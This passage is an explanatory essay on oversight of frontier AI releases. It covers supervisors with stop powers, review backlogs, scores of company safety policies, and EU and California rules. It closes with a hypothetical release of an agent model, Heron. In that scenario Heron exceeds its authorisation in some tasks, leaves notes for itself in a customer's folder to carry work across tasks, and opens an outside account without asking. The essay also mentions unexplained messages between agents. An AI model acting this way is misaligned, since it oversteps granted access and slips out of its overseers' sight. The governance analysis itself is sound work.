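In October, before OpenAI announced these agreements, Rosenbacke and colleagues criticised this kind of arrangement in response to Anthropic, which had compared its own plan for embedded evaluators to bank supervision. They argued that, unlike a bank supervisor, an embedded evaluator depends on the company for money, has no established series of measures that escalates from a question to an order, and has no power to issue such an order.

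They propose a supervisory team in each company, paid from a fund to which all the companies contribute. A concern would go to a named executive, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person who holds the stop would not report to the chief executive. They could block a short, published list of actions:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing
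- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting autonomous agents work outside a sandbox

A company might refuse a supervisor who can block its launches, because the supervisor doesn't bear the losses from wrongly blocking one and a company that accepts a supervisor alone may fall behind one that doesn't. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that the power to stop a launch take effect only once a set number of companies have signed. Supervisors would also add their own inconsistency, since the team at one company might be stricter than the team at another, and they would still need the company's help to understand what they were reviewing.

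Assessors' reports can have some influence even if the assessors cannot block a sign-off, provided they can publish freely. Stelling and colleagues examined twelve companies' policies in 2025 and found that none promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want companies to publish how long each new generation of model took to build and how long an independent team took to review it. An independent body would decide beforehand what counts as a complete review. Checking can be slow even with full access. OpenAI's engineers noticed the messages between agents in May 2026, but the company needed about two months, until an audit in July, to understand them.

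Reviewers can fall behind even when the two figures look healthy. Suppose each model takes 150 days to build and 90 to check, but the company builds several at once and finishes one every 60 days. With a single review team, the review of the first model ends 90 days after the model is ready. The review of the sixth ends 240 days after that model is ready, on the day the company finishes its tenth. The backlog keeps growing even though each model takes less time to check than to build.

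Rosenbacke and colleagues partly anticipate this. They treat the comparison as a warning sign and care more about *review debt*, the unresolved findings that a company carries from one model to the next. Under their proposal, each company would publish a rule for what it must resolve before the next major step. The number of finished models still waiting for a review would be a useful third figure.

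For now, they ask companies only to publish their arrangements, because a company can do that alone. Contracts and laws would come later. Their evidence is mostly a list of fifty older mechanisms, from referees to quarantine, chosen to illustrate the argument. They accept that no theory they cite establishes that the measures will work. Three of the four also work on tools for this kind of decision review, which they disclose.

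### How current policies score

Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve policies from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%. On governance, Anthropic scored 49%, the Emirati company G42 38% and OpenAI 35%, and the median was 20%. A company that copied the best policy on each governance criterion would have scored 75%.

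| Part of governance | Highest score | The others |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for go or no-go decisions | 75% (six companies) | Ten of twelve scored at least 50% |
| Named risk owners | 75% (Microsoft) | Nine scored 25% or less |
| Advisory committee | 90% (OpenAI) | Next best 25% |
| Staff who challenge management | 50% (OpenAI, G42, NVIDIA) | Seven scored 10% or less |
| Internal audit | 50% (Microsoft) | Seven scored 0%, including OpenAI |
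| Board risk committee | 90% (OpenAI, Naver) | Nine scored 10% or less |
| Protection for speaking up | 90% (Anthropic, G42) | OpenAI scored 25% |

Most companies describe how they approve a model much better than they describe who may object. OpenAI scored only 50% for challenging management's decisions, partly because its leaders can decide without the Safety Advisory Group.

The scores measure whether a company has made a promise, not whether the promise is good or the company keeps it. They are also somewhat noisy. One researcher scored the governance criteria, two others reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. Readers therefore can't tell how much two people would have differed if they had scored the policies separately. The team's organisation, SaferAI, discloses that it helped G42 write its policy. Anthropic has since replaced the version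 of its policy that was scored.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, the AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and a company can show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice. The Code asks signatories to define who is responsible for these risks at every level. It presumes that a company has done so if it assigns four roles, as appropriate to the risks:

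- *oversight*, by a board committee or an independent body
- *ownership*, by executives who run activities such as research or product development
- *support and monitoring*, by an executive who does not run those activities
- *assurance*, by someone such as a head of internal audit

This is close to Schuett's three lines with a board above them. OpenAI's merger of safety and research would be hard to reconcile with the third role if the new vice president held that role, but the company may have given it to someone else.

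California's law, SB 53, is less specific about roles. Large developers must publish a safety framework describing how they manage risk, including risks from internal use, and must give staff an anonymous way to report dangers. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The fine also gives companies a reason to promise less. For example, OpenAI wrote a framework for these rules but applies its processes to internal deployments only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

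Neither set of rules appears to give any particular employee or outsider a veto over a release. A company could assign all four roles in the European rules, publish its framework as California requires, and still let the chief executive overrule everyone.

### One release from start to finish

Suppose a company has trained a model called Heron, which can work alone for hours on a customer's computers. The chief executive delegates the release decision to Nadia, whose name goes on the record. Omar, who reports to the board, makes sure the review follows the rules and decides on restarts.

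On 2 March, before the final tests, five reviewers agree on three options: a public release, a release to vetted businesses, or a hold. They set two pass marks. The filter must block at least 95% of requests for help with weapons, and Heron may exceed its authorisation in no more than 2% of tasks. The results must meet both marks even at the unfavourable end of the margin of error. The company also selects Heron at random for a second panel.

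The results arrive on 20 March. The filter blocks 1,960 of 2,000 requests, and Heron oversteps in 7 of 1,000 tasks. Allowing for sampling error, the filter's block rate could be as low as about 97% and Heron's overstep rate as high as about 1.4%. Heron passes both tests even at those values. Nadia's team writes a safety case for releasing Heron to vetted businesses, and another team writes the case against releasing it.

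The reviewers then judge the file independently. Four of them favour the vetted release. Ines, a security engineer, prefers a hold because six of the seven oversteps came from the 60 tasks that lasted more than eight hours, a rate of 10%, and businesses are likely to give Heron long tasks. In the discussion, a colleague says six cases are too few to judge by. Ines answers that even the low end of the margin of error is nearly 4%, about twice the pass mark.

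The other four still favour release, but Nadia has to answer the dissent in writing. She accepts the point about long tasks and limits Heron to four hours per task until it passes a test with 600 long tasks. Ines would still rather hold the model, and the register records her view.

Meanwhile, the three members of the second panel have read the original file but not Ines's dissent. They unanimously approve a vetted release with no time limit. Under the company's rules, the stricter decision stands, so Heron launches on 6 April with the time limit. But the company now knows that it has the limit only because Ines was on the first panel. It changes its standard tests to report long tasks separately.

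At 02:10 on 9 May, a monitor flags unusual activity at one customer. Tomás, the engineer on call, can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so at 02:40 he stops all of Heron's independent tasks. Ordinary chat continues. Omar has 48 hours to review the stop, and the tasks stay off if he doesn't reach a decision.

Investigators find that Heron had left notes for itself in the customer's shared folder so that each new task could continue where the last one ended. It had worked this way for 20 hours and had opened an account with an outside service without asking. Nobody on either panel, including Ines, had foreseen the notes. By this time the test of 600 long tasks has finished, and Heron overstepped in 31 of them (5.2%).

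Nadia asks for a full restart because only one customer was affected. On the evening of 10 May, Omar allows short tasks to resume after engineers have stopped Heron from carrying notes over. The four-hour limit stays, and the register records his reasons and Nadia's objection.

In July, another team wants to release a model that can work for ten hours at a time and oversteps in 4% of long tasks. Its reviewers look up Heron's file. The team can either bring the rate below 2% or explain in writing why its model should have a different standard.
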